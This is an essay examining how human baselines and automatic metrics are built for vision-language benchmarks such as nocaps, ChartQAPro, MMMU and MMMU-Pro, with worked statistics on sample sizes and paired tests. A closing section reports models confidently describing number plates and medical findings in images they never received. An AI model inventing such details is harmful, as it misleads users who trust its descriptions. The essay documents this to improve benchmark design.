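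The researchers showed the workers a list of the objects in each photograph, because one worker in a pilot study had described a red panda as a "brown rodent". The models had to recognise the objects themselves. When the researchers gave similar labels to their best model, its CIDEr score on photographs with only unfamiliar objects rose from 71.7 to 86.7. People scored 95.7 on the same photographs, so the labels account for much of the gap, but not all of it.

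By the end of 2020, according to Microsoft's *VinVL*, the company had a system that scored 92.5 on CIDEr and "substantially surpasses human performance" on nocaps. The same announcement adds that the model is "by no means" at the human level of understanding, which is a fair qualification because CIDEr measures shared phrases.

Human judges did not agree with the order that CIDEr gave. Yang, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Paraphrasing Is All You Need for Novel Object Captioning*, showed 24 people captions for 60 nocaps photographs. Some came from a VinVL system, some from the researchers' own model, called P2C, and some from people. The judges guessed whether a person had written each caption and rated it from 1 to 5 in three respects:

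| | VinVL system | P2C | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr (all validation photographs) | 91.4 | 97.2 | 87.1 |
| Judged to be written by a person | 25% | 43% | 53% |
| First rating | 3.99 | 4.06 | 4.09 |
| Second rating | 3.70 | 4.33 | 4.44 |
| Third rating | 3.46 | 4.24 | 4.18 |

The ratings cover fluency, correctness and detail, but the paper's table and text list them in different orders, so it is unclear which scores belong to which quality. This doesn't affect the main result. The VinVL system had a higher CIDEr score than people, but the judges rated it lower on all four questions. They rated P2C about as highly as people, although its CIDEr score was ten points higher.

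Yang and colleagues trained their own version of VinVL because Microsoft had not released the model that scored 92.5. Their version scored 88.3 on the test set, and the original might have done better with the judges. The study was also small, and its authors stood to benefit from a weak result for VinVL. Even so, their version had a three-point lead over the human score, which was enough for the kind of claim Microsoft made.

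It is also unclear what the rebuilt system's overall lead means. Its test score was 94.5 against 80.6 for people on photographs with only familiar objects, but 77.9 against 91.6 on photographs with only unfamiliar ones. The overall lead therefore came from photographs with at least some familiar objects, although nocaps is meant to test unfamiliar ones. People also scored higher overall on SPICE (14.6 to 12.6), which compares the objects, properties and relationships in captions instead of their phrases.

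### What the metrics are good for

The case for these metrics is mainly practical. Asking people to judge every answer is slow and expensive, and another group may reach different conclusions. A program can score thousands of answers in minutes and give the same result every time. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) describes a public server that scores everyone's captions with the same code for BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE and CIDEr, which removes one source of disagreement between research groups.

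The metrics can also rank similar systems quite well. Vedantam and colleagues compared five captioning systems on 100 photographs. They counted how often each system beat the others according to people and according to CIDEr, and the two counts had a correlation of 0.98. The sample of systems was small, and CIDEr put two closely related ones in the wrong order, but it clearly separated the better systems from the worse.

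The metrics were much less reliable on individual sentences. When both sentences came from machines, CIDEr matched human judgments on 72% of pairs and BLEU-4 on 64%, compared with 50% for guessing. These errors largely cancel out over many photographs, provided they don't favour one system.

That condition is reasonable for two versions of the same model. T5 scored 318.6 on VisualMRC with the page's text alone and 335.9 when it also received the layout. Both versions had the same chance to learn the workers' phrasing because they trained on the same answers, so the improvement probably comes from better reading. The condition fails when a model trained on the reference style is compared with a person who has never seen it.

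The 0.98 also reflects only judgments of similarity. The people in that experiment saw two machine-written sentences and chose the one more similar to a human-written sentence. They were not asked which was the better description, and Vedantam and colleagues stress that "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like". A metric can measure resemblance to the references well and still be a poor guide to whether a person or a model gave the better answer.

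### BERTScore

BERTScore is designed to recognise the same meaning in different words. A language model turns each word of the answer and the reference into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in that sentence. BERTScore then pairs each word in the answer with the most similar word in the reference and averages these similarities to get precision. To get recall, it pairs each word in the reference with the most similar word in the answer and averages those similarities. It then combines precision and recall as ROUGE-L does.

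This should help a person who writes "make up" where the reference has "percentage". It does little to catch wrong numbers, because "17.3%" and "77.3%" have the same role in the sentence and their numerical representations are likely to be close.

Raw BERTScores also tend to fall within a narrow range. On VisualMRC, M4C scored 85.1 when it saw only the question, and the worker scored 91.9. The worker's 0.7-point lead over the better model is therefore larger than it looks. Some researchers rescale the score so that unrelated texts get about zero.

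Ghiasvand and colleagues used the rescaled version of BERTScore for the photo critiques. People scored 0.114, and on 8% of the photographs their critiques resembled one another less than unrelated texts would. These low scores mostly reflect real disagreement, since one critic may write about the light and another about the crop. All nine models scored below people, between 0.055 and 0.103. But Gemma's score rose from 0.103 to 0.164 when the researchers asked for 30 to 60 words, so BERTScore was as sensitive to length as ROUGE-L.

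The researchers also withheld the photographs, much as Tanaka and colleagues had withheld the web pages. On a subset of 500 posts, the small model LLaVA-1.6 scored 0.056 with the photograph and 0.090 with only the post's title and text. GPT-5.5 fell from 0.099 with the photograph to 0.062 without it. BERTScore can therefore reflect some of the benefit a strong model gets from the photograph, but it can also give a weaker model a higher score when the photograph is missing.

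### Language models as graders

Researchers increasingly use language models to grade the answers. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested four such graders (GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5) on two tasks, and the results were much better on one than on the other.

In the first task, language models rated how similar in substance a model's critique was to a person's, from 1 to 5. Two people rated the same 150 pairs. They gave the same rating on 32% of them and were within one point of each other on 74%. Depending on the model, the language models' ratings were within one point of the human ratings on 73% to 86% of pairs, so they agreed with people about as well as the two people agreed with each other. That is encouraging, though the two people didn't agree often enough to set a high standard. The language models also gave lower ratings on average, with means from 1.81 to 2.57, compared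 with 2.59 for people.

In the second task, the graders saw a photograph with two critiques, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the more useful one. They disagreed sharply about the two smallest models tested. GPT-4o preferred the model's critique in 73% and 81% of pairs, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 11% and 9% of the same pairs. All four graders preferred the critiques of the two strongest models, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5, to those by people.

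Length affected these choices too. Claude Opus 5 preferred Gemma's critiques to the human ones in 67% of pairs when Gemma could write up to 150 words, but in only 46% when the limit was 60. Only Gemma was given a word limit. No human judges took part in this second task, so the results can't show which grader or limit came closest to human opinion.

Most VQA answers should be easier to grade than photo critiques. A grader with the reference answer about Cape Verde only has to tell that "77.3%" matches it and "17.3%" does not. This is closer to the similarity task than to choosing the more useful critique. The worker's 3,000 answers on VisualMRC would be a good test of this, because a second person has already checked whether they are correct.

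## ChartQAPro and other small human panels

The VisualMRC baseline came from one worker who answered 3,000 questions. Many newer benchmarks have human baselines from just as few people answering far fewer questions. For *ChartQAPro*, Masry, Islam and colleagues (2025) collected 1,341 charts, including dashboards and infographics, from 157 online sources and prepared 1,948 questions about them. They wanted a harder test because Claude Sonnet 3.5 had already scored 90.5% on ChartQA, an older chart benchmark.

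ChartQAPro's human baseline comes from one graduate student at the research team's institution, whom the paper describes as an expert. The student answered 50 random questions from each of five categories, with the same instructions as the models. Numeric answers counted as correct if they were within 5% of the reference answer, because people often have to estimate values from the height of a bar. Years and multiple-choice letters had to match exactly, and other text answers could earn partial credit through ANLS, a measure of string similarity.

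| Category | Questions in the benchmark | Student (50 questions) | 95% confidence interval | Claude Sonnet 3.5 (all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoid | 1,081 | 80.00 | 67–89 | 53.61 |
| Conversational | 311 | 88.70 | 77–95 | 43.84 |
| Fact-checking | 244 | 92.00 | 81–97 | 65.16 |
| Multiple choice | 214 | 94.00 | 84–98 | 78.03 |
| Hypothetical | 98 | 70.42 | 57–81 | 46.11 |
| **All** | **1,948** | **85.02** | **81–89** | **55.81** |

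(The intervals are calculated from the scores, treating every answer as right or wrong. Partial credit makes some of them slightly too wide.)

Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best of the 21 models tested. Its scores, from runs in which it reasoned step by step before answering, are below the student's interval in every category.

The student's overall score of 85.02 gives the five categories equal weight, while Claude's 55.81 weights them by their number of questions. With Claude's weighting, the student's score would be about 83.9, which would narrow the gap from 29 points to 28. The margin of error on the student's score would grow from 4.3 points either way to 6.5, because more than half of the score would depend on the 50 factoid questions.

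### What 50 questions can show

Suppose someone answers 42 of 50 random questions correctly, or 84%. *StateSight* uses the Wilson formula to calculate confidence intervals for its model scores, and the same formula works here:

interval = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of correct answers (0.84), n is the number of questions (50) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from 71.5% to 91.7%. Someone with 42 correct answers could therefore have a true accuracy on such questions anywhere from about 72% to about 92%, with luck in the draw explaining the difference from 84%.

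The interval is narrower if the sample covers much of the benchmark and the aim is only to estimate the person's score on that benchmark. The student answered 50 of the 98 hypothetical questions, which cuts the margin by about 30%. The factoid sample was 50 of 1,081 questions, which cuts the margin by only about 2%.

Small samples are a bigger problem when a model scores close to people. If a person and a model answer separate random samples of the same size, the number of questions each needs is roughly:

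n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true scores, and 7.85 is the factor for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a person whose true score is 85%, this gives:

| Model's true score | Gap | Questions needed for each |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 30 points | 33 |
| 65% | 20 points | 70 |
| 75% | 10 points | 250 |
| 80% | 5 points | 900 |
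| 83% | 2 points | 5,300 |

Fifty questions are plenty to detect a 30-point gap between human and model scores. Detecting a five-point gap takes 900 questions, and detecting a two-point gap takes more than ChartQAPro has.

### More questions or more people

All these intervals account for chance in the choice of questions, but as with the single VisualMRC worker, they don't show how well another person would do.

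A simple formula separates the two sources of error. Suppose k people each answer m different random questions, and s is the standard deviation of their true scores, a measure of how much people differ in ability. The standard error of their average score is then about:

standard error = √(s²/k + p(1 − p)/(k × m))

The first term depends on the number of people and the second on the total number of answers. If the average score is 85% and s is five points (an invented value), the margins are:

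| People | Questions each | Answers in total | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 250 | ±10.8 points |
| 1 | 2,500 | 2,500 | ±9.9 points |
| 10 | 25 | 250 | ±5.4 points |

Giving one person ten times as many questions barely reduces the margin of error, but spreading the original 250 questions over ten people halves it without requiring more answers.

A study with only one participant can't estimate s. ChartQAPro hints that careful people differ on its questions. Seven of its authors, all with expertise in visualization, reviewed questions that others had written, and at first agreed with the writers only 66.17% of the time. Some of that disagreement came from faulty questions and answers, which they corrected before the student took the test, so it overstates how much people differ on the finished benchmark.

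*MVP-Bench* (Li, Xie and Kan, 2024) uses pairs of pictures in which one detail changes the meaning of the scene, such as a gun in place of a tennis racket. The paper reports separate scores for two annotators, who answered a random 20% of the questions. On multiple-choice questions about a single image, one scored 91.30% and the other 95.65%, a difference of four questions out of 92. On every other part of the test, they were within one question of each other.

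Separate scores are more informative than an average, and these make it less likely that the baseline reflects one unusual person. But two people are too few to estimate how much people differ. The standard formula for the mean of two scores gives a 95% margin of about 28 points on those multiple-choice questions, because two people can easily score alike by coincidence. The scores are also high partly because of how the questions were chosen. Two of the authors checked 3,205 candidates and kept only the 1,872 they both accepted, which removed many questions on which people might have disagreed.

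*StateSight* has the opposite weakness to ChartQAPro, with thirty people but few questions. Its three tasks are to work out which faces of a folded cube lie opposite each other, to count the blocks in a tower including hidden ones, and to count connected regions in a grid. All thirty adults answered the same 20 items per task, while the models answered 300:

| Task | People | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
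|---|---|---|---|
| Cube nets | 80.8 | 59.3 | 53.3 |
| Block towers | 68.8 | 33.3 | 18.7 |
| Connected grids | 64.3 | 28.3 | 7.3 |

The study calculates the human intervals from the thirty participants' scores and the model intervals from the 300 items. The human intervals therefore allow for luck in the choice of people but not in the choice of items. If the 20 towers happened to be easy, any group of thirty people would have benefited. For this reason, the study presents the gaps between people and models as descriptive and does not test them for significance.

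Chance in which items were chosen is still unlikely to explain the gaps. It would matter most if everyone got exactly the same items right and wrong. Even then, the margin of error would be 17 to 21 points, depending on the task, while GPT-5.5 trails people by 21.5 points on cube nets and about 36 on the other two tasks.

The difference in test conditions is a more serious concern, and confidence intervals don't account for it. Both models ran with reasoning switched off, and GPT-5.5 received the images at low detail, while people had no time limit and could zoom in. The scores are evidence that people who take their time do better than these models when the models answer without reasoning. The models might have scored much higher with reasoning switched on.

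### Testing people and models on the same questions

When a person and a model answer the same questions, as on VisualMRC, researchers can compare them question by question, which removes much of the luck of the draw. Suppose a person gets 85% of 1,000 questions right and a model gets 80% (the numbers are invented):

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person right** | 750 | 100 |
| **Person wrong** | 50 | 100 |

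The 850 questions that both got right or both got wrong don't help to decide who is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 150. If the person and the model were equally good, those 150 should split about evenly, and the test measures how far they are from doing so:

χ² = (100 − 50)² / (100 + 50) = 16.7

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 16.7 less than once in ten thousand times.

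Pairing also reduces the number of questions needed. If either the person or the model, but not both, is right on 15% of the questions, as in this example, about 460 shared questions are enough to detect a five-point gap, compared with 900 each in separate samples. The reduction is larger when the person and the model tend to miss the same questions, and disappears when their mistakes are unrelated.

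The models answered every ChartQAPro question, including the 250 the student answered, so anyone with the student's individual answers could run a paired test without collecting new data.

Even a paired test can't make up for a very small sample. On one set of 102 yes/no questions in MVP-Bench, GPT-4o scored 93.14% and the two annotators scored 98.04% and 97.06%. (MVP-Bench labels these pictures as manipulated in its human comparison, but they are probably the natural ones, since GPT-4o scored 90% on natural pictures in the full test and 74% on manipulated ones.) The better annotator answered five more questions correctly than GPT-4o. In the case most favourable to finding a difference, those five would be the only questions on which exactly one of them was right. A five-to-nothing split would still occur by chance 6% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. GPT-4o was much further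 behind the annotators on most other parts of the test.

In *APPCON-BENCH*, Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) used McNemar's test on a much larger set of answers. They tested whether people and models can recognise a material, such as a glossy metal, when the lighting or the object's shape changes. They recruited 420 people through Prolific, an online platform, and collected seven answers to each of 3,000 trials, an average of 50 trials per person. Twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, also answered each trial seven times.

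In the simplest task, participants saw a reference object and chose which of two others was made of the same material. People were right 80.2% of the time, and the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right 77.0% of the time. People also led on the three harder matching tasks, and Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues report that these leads were significant over every model, with p-values below 0.005. Gemma-4-31B scored higher than people, 71.2% to 63.3%, on a task with no reference object, where participants judged whether two objects were made of the same material. Three other models scored between 62.8% and 64.7% on this task, too close to the human score for the test to distinguish them from people.

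The p-values on the matching tasks may overstate the evidence. McNemar's test assumes independent pairs, but seven people looking at the same picture are likely to share some mistakes, and seven runs of one model will share even more. If the 3,000 trials are split evenly among the five tasks, each has 600, and the 3.2-point gap on the simplest task is about 19 trials. With one pair per trial, a gap of that size would reach a p-value of 0.005 only if people and Qwen3.8-27B differed on fewer than about 47 trials. Their reported agreement (a kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) implies that they differed on more than 100. The researchers therefore probably counted individual answers as separate pairs, which would exaggerate the evidence for people's small lead, though people may well be better at the task.

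Because people and models saw the same pictures, the researchers could also check where each did better, regardless of the p-values. Qwen3.8-27B was right 79.9% of the time when only the lighting changed, compared with 77.3% for people, but people led by 83.1% to 74.1% when only the shape changed. The model could have scored higher than people overall on a benchmark with more lighting changes and fewer shape changes.

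### Specialists and majority votes

Scores from panels of the same size can also mean different things. The VisReason benchmark, from *Can MLLMs Reason Beyond Language?*, has 1,505 questions in ten categories, such as geolocation, Sudoku and spotting differences between pictures. Ten graduate students averaged 71.4%, and the best model, Gemini-3-Pro, averaged 47.5%. Because each student worked on categories they were good at, 71.4% is roughly the score of a team that divides up the work, and a single student who answered everything would probably score lower. MMMU's expert panels, covered in the next section, take this division of work further.

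Assigning people to categories also makes the category scores harder to interpret. The students scored 80.0% on geolocation and 45.6% on Sudoku. Because different students answered different categories, Sudoku may be harder or its students may have been weaker, and the scores don't show which. On geolocation, Gemini-3-Pro scored 76.0%, four points below the students, and a different choice of student could easily reverse that order.

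The overall gap of 24 points is more reliable, though it also depends on the mix of categories. On spotting differences, which required drawing a box around each one, the students scored 77.4% and Gemini-3-Pro scored 4.8%. Without the two categories that require boxes, the gap is 16 points. The researchers also ran Gemini-3-Pro at low reasoning effort to save money. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, gained five points when they raised its effort from low to high, so Gemini-3-Pro might have come somewhat closer to the students with more effort.

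*MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) consists of questions about why characters in picture stories behave as they do. For example, a woman at a dinner who reaches for her phone may be curious or may miss her family. Several motives can be right at once, and an answer counts as an exact match only if it includes all the right ones and no others. The human baseline is the majority vote of three graduate students. It scored 60.7% to 78.6% on the four versions of the task, while the best model on each scored 30.7% to 52.9%.

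A vote usually scores higher than its members. If three people are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability:

3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.70 this is 78.4%, almost the same as the panel's best result, so the typical student may have scored nearer 70% on that version of the task. The advantage of voting would be smaller if the students tended to make the same mistakes. Comparing the panel's vote with a single model is uneven, but even at 70% a student would be 17 points ahead of the best model, so the vote alone can't account for the human lead.

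The reference answers came from three other computer science graduate students, trained by a researcher with a background in psychology. Keeping this group separate from the test takers was sensible, because people who help write the answers have an advantage when they take the test. But the two groups had similar backgrounds, and questions about motives leave a lot to judgement, so some of the human score may reflect a shared way of reading the stories. A panel of retired teachers, for example, might match the reference answers less often even if they understood the characters just as well.

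Chung and colleagues took more care over the uncertainty of the model scores, calculating confidence intervals by resampling whole stories. The same approach would have suited VisualMRC's images. Intervals for the human vote would also have to account for the choice of students, but a single vote by three people provides too little information for that.

### When a small panel is enough

People usually defend small panels by saying that they are cheap and that the gap between human and model scores is too large for the details to matter. For ChartQAPro in early 2025, this was right. If people's true scores have a standard deviation of ten points, about the same as the VisualPuzzles volunteers' scores, the margin of error around the student's weighted score would be about 21 points, including the variation due to which questions were chosen. That is still less than the 28-point gap. The student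 was probably better than average at reading charts, but the average graduate student would have had to be far worse to score below Claude Sonnet 3.5.

Cost is a good reason not to recruit a panel of 400 people, but a much weaker one not to add a second and third student. At one or two minutes per question, 250 questions would take each student about four to eight hours. Two more students would have given the team a first idea of how much people differ, with a tiny fraction of the work that went into the benchmark.

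The defence also stops holding as models improve. CharXiv, a benchmark of 2,323 charts from scientific papers, is an example. Its descriptive questions cover basic chart elements, such as axis labels, and its reasoning questions require combining several elements. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab, the validation set has 1,000 charts, each with four descriptive questions and one reasoning question.

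Participants in CharXiv's human study scored 92.1% on descriptive questions and 80.5% on reasoning questions. The benchmark's developers found these scores surprisingly low, since the questions need no advanced subject knowledge, and suspected that participants had made mistakes or that the automated grading had marked some answers unfairly. They still considered the benchmark useful because models scored far below people. That was reasonable in 2024, when correcting a few points of human error would only have widened the gap.

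By 2026, models had passed the human baseline on the original CharXiv. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-written data to AI developers, lists GPT-5.5 at 94.6%, Qwen 3.8-Max at 94.1% and GPT-5.4 at 93.4%. These scores combine descriptive and reasoning questions, so the matching human score is an average of 92.1% on descriptive questions and 80.5% on reasoning questions. With four descriptive questions for every reasoning question, that average is 89.8%. All three models would rank above humans whatever the mix, because they score higher than 92.1%.

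The developers' doubts about the human scores now matter, because if careless mistakes or unfair marking lowered those scores by five points, correcting for them would erase GPT-5.5's lead. Tools could also give a model an advantage over someone reading by eye, since a model that can run code can enlarge part of a crowded chart or measure a bar in pixels. GPT-5.5 ran at the "xHigh" setting, which specifies how much it reasons but not which tools it has. The models have passed the human scores on CharXiv, but this is weak evidence that they read charts better than a careful person with the same tools.

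Mercor also tested the models on an extended version of the benchmark with held-out questions. GPT-5.5 fell to 82.7%, Qwen 3.8-Max to 82.9% and GPT-5.4 to 82.7%. The new questions may be harder, or the models may have become too familiar with the old ones, which have been public since 2024. A small human panel could help show which. If people also dropped by about ten points, the new questions would be harder. If they stayed near 90%, familiarity would be the more likely explanation. About 200 questions from each version would be enough to detect a drop from 90% to 80%. Because the same people would answer both sets, differences in ability between participants would largely cancel out, and even three or four people could give a useful answer.

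## MMMU: experts as the human standard

MMMU's questions come from college courses in 30 subjects, including music, accounting, pharmacy and mechanical engineering. Hardly anyone could answer questions in all of them, whereas the graduate student who set the human baseline on ChartQAPro could answer questions in every category. According to *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2024), about 50 university students gathered the 11,550 questions from exams, quizzes and textbooks. One question shows three breast MRI scans and asks what caused the finding in the left breast. Another asks for a voltage in a circuit diagram. About 94% of the questions are multiple choice, usually with four options.

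MMMU is meant to test perception, subject knowledge and reasoning together. Yue and colleagues wanted to track progress towards "Expert AGI", a proposed level of AI that matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a broad range of tasks. They caution that no MMMU score corresponds directly to that percentile.

### Ninety students and three figures

The human scores in the preprint *MMMU* (2023) come from 90 college seniors, three for each subject, who each answered the 30 validation questions in their own subject. They could consult their textbooks but could not search the internet. The preprint reports 76.2% for the "worst" expert, 82.6% for the "medium" one and 88.6% for the "best". The MMMU team added human experts to the leaderboard on the benchmark's website on 31 January 2024.

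"Expert" overstates these students' expertise. A final-year undergraduate in a medical subject knows far more about medicine than a random adult, but reading breast scans is a radiologist's job. Access to textbooks probably also raised the students' scores. To keep answers out of the models' training data, the researchers had advised question collectors to prefer questions whose answers were in a separate document or at the end of the textbook. A student with the right textbook could have looked up the answers, and the paper doesn't mention any precaution against this.

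The paper also reports that "the Best human expert" achieved 88.6%. This can't be one student's score, because each student answered 30 questions, and 26 correct answers give 86.7% while 27 give 90.0%. But 797 correct answers out of 900 give 88.6%, so the figure must combine the answers of 30 students, one per subject. A later breakdown by the same team lists a low, a medium and a high result for every subject, so the "best expert" score almost certainly combines the results of the top scorer in each subject.

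Picking the top scorer of three students partly selects for luck. Suppose all three students in every subject were equally good and had an 82.5% chance of getting any question right. On 30 questions, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 6.9 points, and the best and worst of three would average about 5.9 points above and below the mean. Averaged across subjects, the worst, medium and best scores would be roughly 77%, 83% and 88%, close to the actual 76.2%, 82.6% and 88.6%. Luck would produce a smaller spread if some questions were hard for everyone and others easy for everyone, so there were probably some real differences between the students. But the three figures are weak evidence of three levels of expertise, and the medium figure, or the average of all 90 students, is a better estimate than the top figure of what such a student can do.

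### One model against thirty specialists

No person has studied all 30 subjects, so the researchers compare a model's score across them with a composite. This is a sensible way to test whether a model knows each subject about as well as someone who has studied it, but no individual could meet that standard. If a student scored 88.6% in their own subject and 40% in the other 29 (an invented figure, well above guessing), their overall score would be 41.6%. GPT-4V, the strongest model when the benchmark appeared, scored 56.8% on the same 900 questions. That may already have been higher than any one person's score would be, though it was almost 20 points below the weakest composite. Nobody has tested this by giving one person the whole set.

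The composite can also mislead in the model's favour, because a model can exceed the overall figure and still score below the specialists in many subjects. In the later breakdown, which covers about two thirds of the validation questions, the high result is 100% in physics and 65% in biology. A model that scored 89% in both would be well above the biology student but clearly below the physics student. Each of these results comes from one student and no more than 24 questions, so neither is strong evidence about physicists or biologists in general.

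### MMMU-Pro and its estimated human score

Some MMMU questions can be answered without their images. One asks the reader to label the five stages of a bacteriophage infection in a figure. Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, answered that it could not see the image but that the standard order was attachment, penetration, biosynthesis, maturation and lysis, which was correct. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced a harder version of the benchmark to address this problem.

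MMMU-Pro gave the MMMU questions to four text-only models, ten times each, and required an answer even when a model replied that it needed the image. It removed every question that at least three of the four models answered correctly more than five times, then sampled 1,800 of the rest. People working with GPT-4o expanded the options from four to ten, and reviewers dropped another 70 questions, which left 1,730. In a "vision" version, the model receives a photo or screenshot of the whole question and no separate text. The official overall score is the average of the ten-option and vision scores.

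No one took the new test for the human baseline. Yue and colleagues considered a new study too slow and expensive, so they estimated the human score from the old one. Of the 1,730 questions, 577 came from the validation set that the 90 students had answered. The students had been asked to write out their working, and the researchers divided the answers by whether they had done so:

| | Low | Medium | High |
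|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with working | 413 | 462 | 491 |
| Correct, without working | 22 | 12 | 20 |
| **Score with four options** | **75.4%** | **82.1%** | **88.6%** |
| Credit given for answers without working | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| **Estimated score with ten options** | **73.0%** | **80.8%** | **85.4%** |

(The paper misprints the low group's counts for answers without working. The 22 correct answers shown here are the number that fits its other figures.)

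The students' four-option scores are measurements, since they are calculated from the students' earlier answers to the questions that remained after filtering. These scores are nearly the same as on the full validation set, whereas GPT-4o's score fell from 69.1% to 64.7%. The filter therefore removed questions that were easier for models but not for the students, as intended.

The ten-option scores depend on assumptions. The researchers treated every answer without working as a guess and gave it little credit. This is harsh on a student who knew the answer and saw no reason to explain it. In computer science, all three students had 17 of 19 questions right, but the "high" student has the lowest estimate because one correct answer came without working. (The formula in the paper also doesn't use the one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly among ten options, though this changes the high estimate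 by less than half a point.)

The other assumption, that every correct answer with working would stay correct after six more wrong options were added, favours people. This is plausible for a physics calculation, but less so for a question about a cartoon's message, where a new option may look better than the one the student chose. GPT-4o lost 10.7 points when the options increased from four to ten, while the estimation method sets the high composite's loss at 3.2. Yue and colleagues call their figure a conservative lower bound, but it is one only if this assumption holds.

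They also assume that the 577 questions represent the other 1,153, which none of the students saw, and that people would do equally well with screenshots. The screenshot assumption is the safest, because students read a question on a screen much as they would on paper. They acknowledge in their limitations that relying on an approximation may have biased the human figures.

### The verdict depends on the expert and the number of options

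Models have now reached the range of these figures. Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* gives results from September 2026 for the version with four options. The company, which runs independent tests of AI models, has since stopped running the benchmark because scores had saturated. For the official version, LLM Reference's *MMMU Pro* collects scores that developers reported themselves. The table shows each model's lead over the matching human composite:

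| Model | Options | Score | Lead over low | Lead over medium | Lead over high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | four | 90.6 | +15.2 | +8.5 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | four | 88.8 | +13.4 | +6.7 | +0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | four | 83.0 | +7.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | official | 84.1 | +11.1 | +3.3 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | official | 83.0 | +10.0 | +2.2 | −2.4 |

All of these models score above the low and medium composites, but only two of the five results are above the high one. GPT-5.6 Sol is just above the high composite with four options and below it on the official version, so a correct score could be cited to show either that it beats the high composite or that it doesn't. Claude Fable 5.1's two-point lead is also small, given that the human figure comes from only 577 answers and has a margin of error of about 2.6 points.

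Vals AI writes that the leading models have "slightly surpassed the upper bound of reported human expert performance". It compares them with the range from the original MMMU, 76.2% to 88.6%, which is the wrong test, although the high composite is 88.6% on both tests, so the error does not affect the comparison. That figure comes from 30 undergraduates, and it is not an upper bound on human performance because specialists with years of practice might well do better.

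The newest scores come from another testing company, Artificial Analysis, whose *MMMU-Pro Benchmark* page listed GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88% in late November 2026. The page doesn't give the number of answer options. With ten options, GPT-6.2 Astra would be 3.6 points above the estimated high composite, and with four it would be level with that composite. Either way, it would be well above the medium composite, so "better than a typical final-year student in each subject" is a safer description of the best models than "better than the best experts".

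### Taking the image away

This kind of comparison measures knowledge, reasoning and sight together. To find out how much the image contributes, researchers ask the same question without it. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) uses four versions of each question: the complete item, the image and options without the question, the question and options without the image, and the options alone. If a model does as well without the image as with it, the benchmark gives no evidence that the model can see.

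The original MMMU paper also tested a text-only GPT-4, which could not see the images. It scored 34.9% on the validation set, compared with 22.1% for random choices and 56.8% for GPT-4V. Most of GPT-4V's advantage over guessing therefore seemed to come from the images, although the two models may also have differed in other ways.

Newer models do much better than older ones when they aren't shown the images. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) gave five smaller models from different companies only the text of each question, eight times. The models averaged 51.2% on MMMU, not far below GPT-4V's 2023 score with the images. Yuan and colleagues then removed questions that these models could answer without the images, questions that almost every model now gets right, and faulty questions. Only 15.7% of the MMMU items remained.

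MMMU-Pro's filter has not kept up either. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested three models on its 1,730 questions without images and without telling them that anything was missing. They then discarded every question that any of the three had answered correctly, which left 428, and looked at the models' scores on those questions with the images:

| Model | All questions, with images | All questions, without images | 428 remaining questions, with images |
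|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 67.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 68.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 72.8% |

Models answered about half of the benchmark correctly without the images, and the researchers discarded 75% of it. Both figures include lucky guesses, so they overstate how much of the benchmark models can answer blind. Asadi and colleagues describe the questions as having four options, so a model that knew nothing would still get 25% right. If the models guessed whenever they had nothing to go on, they had useful information on only 26% to 33% of the questions. Luck inflates the 75% even more. If three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of questions, so the procedure would discard that share of a benchmark even if every question needed its image.

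The scores with and without images may not be comparable. Asadi and colleagues' 81.0% for Gemini-3-Pro matches Google's figure in LLM Reference's list, while Vals AI measured 87.5% with four options. If the runs with images used the official ten-option version and the runs without images used four options, the images would seem to contribute less than they do.

Repeating each question is a simple way to separate luck from knowledge. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning, had a blind model attempt each of its 522 tasks three times. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four every time. One task asks whether a person in a rowboat passed in front of or behind another boat. The model correctly answered "behind" the first time, then changed its answer on the next two attempts. So it is possible to write questions that need their images, but this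 is much harder when the questions come from textbooks, where the text often supplies most of what a student needs.

### Models that describe images they never received

In the blind test, the models often behaved as if they had seen the image. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that didn't exist. The leading models of the time confidently described visual details, including number plates and medical findings, in more than 60% of cases on average. The researchers call such a description a "mirage".

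They also told GPT-5.1 that the images were missing from the MMMU-Pro questions and that it should guess. It did worse in 23 of the 30 subjects than when it was told nothing, and better in only five. One explanation is that when a model behaves as though the image were there, it uses patterns in the questions, or memories of them from its training data, that it doesn't use when asked to guess. Telling the model about the missing image is a common way to find questions that don't need one, but researchers who do this may therefore overlook many of them.

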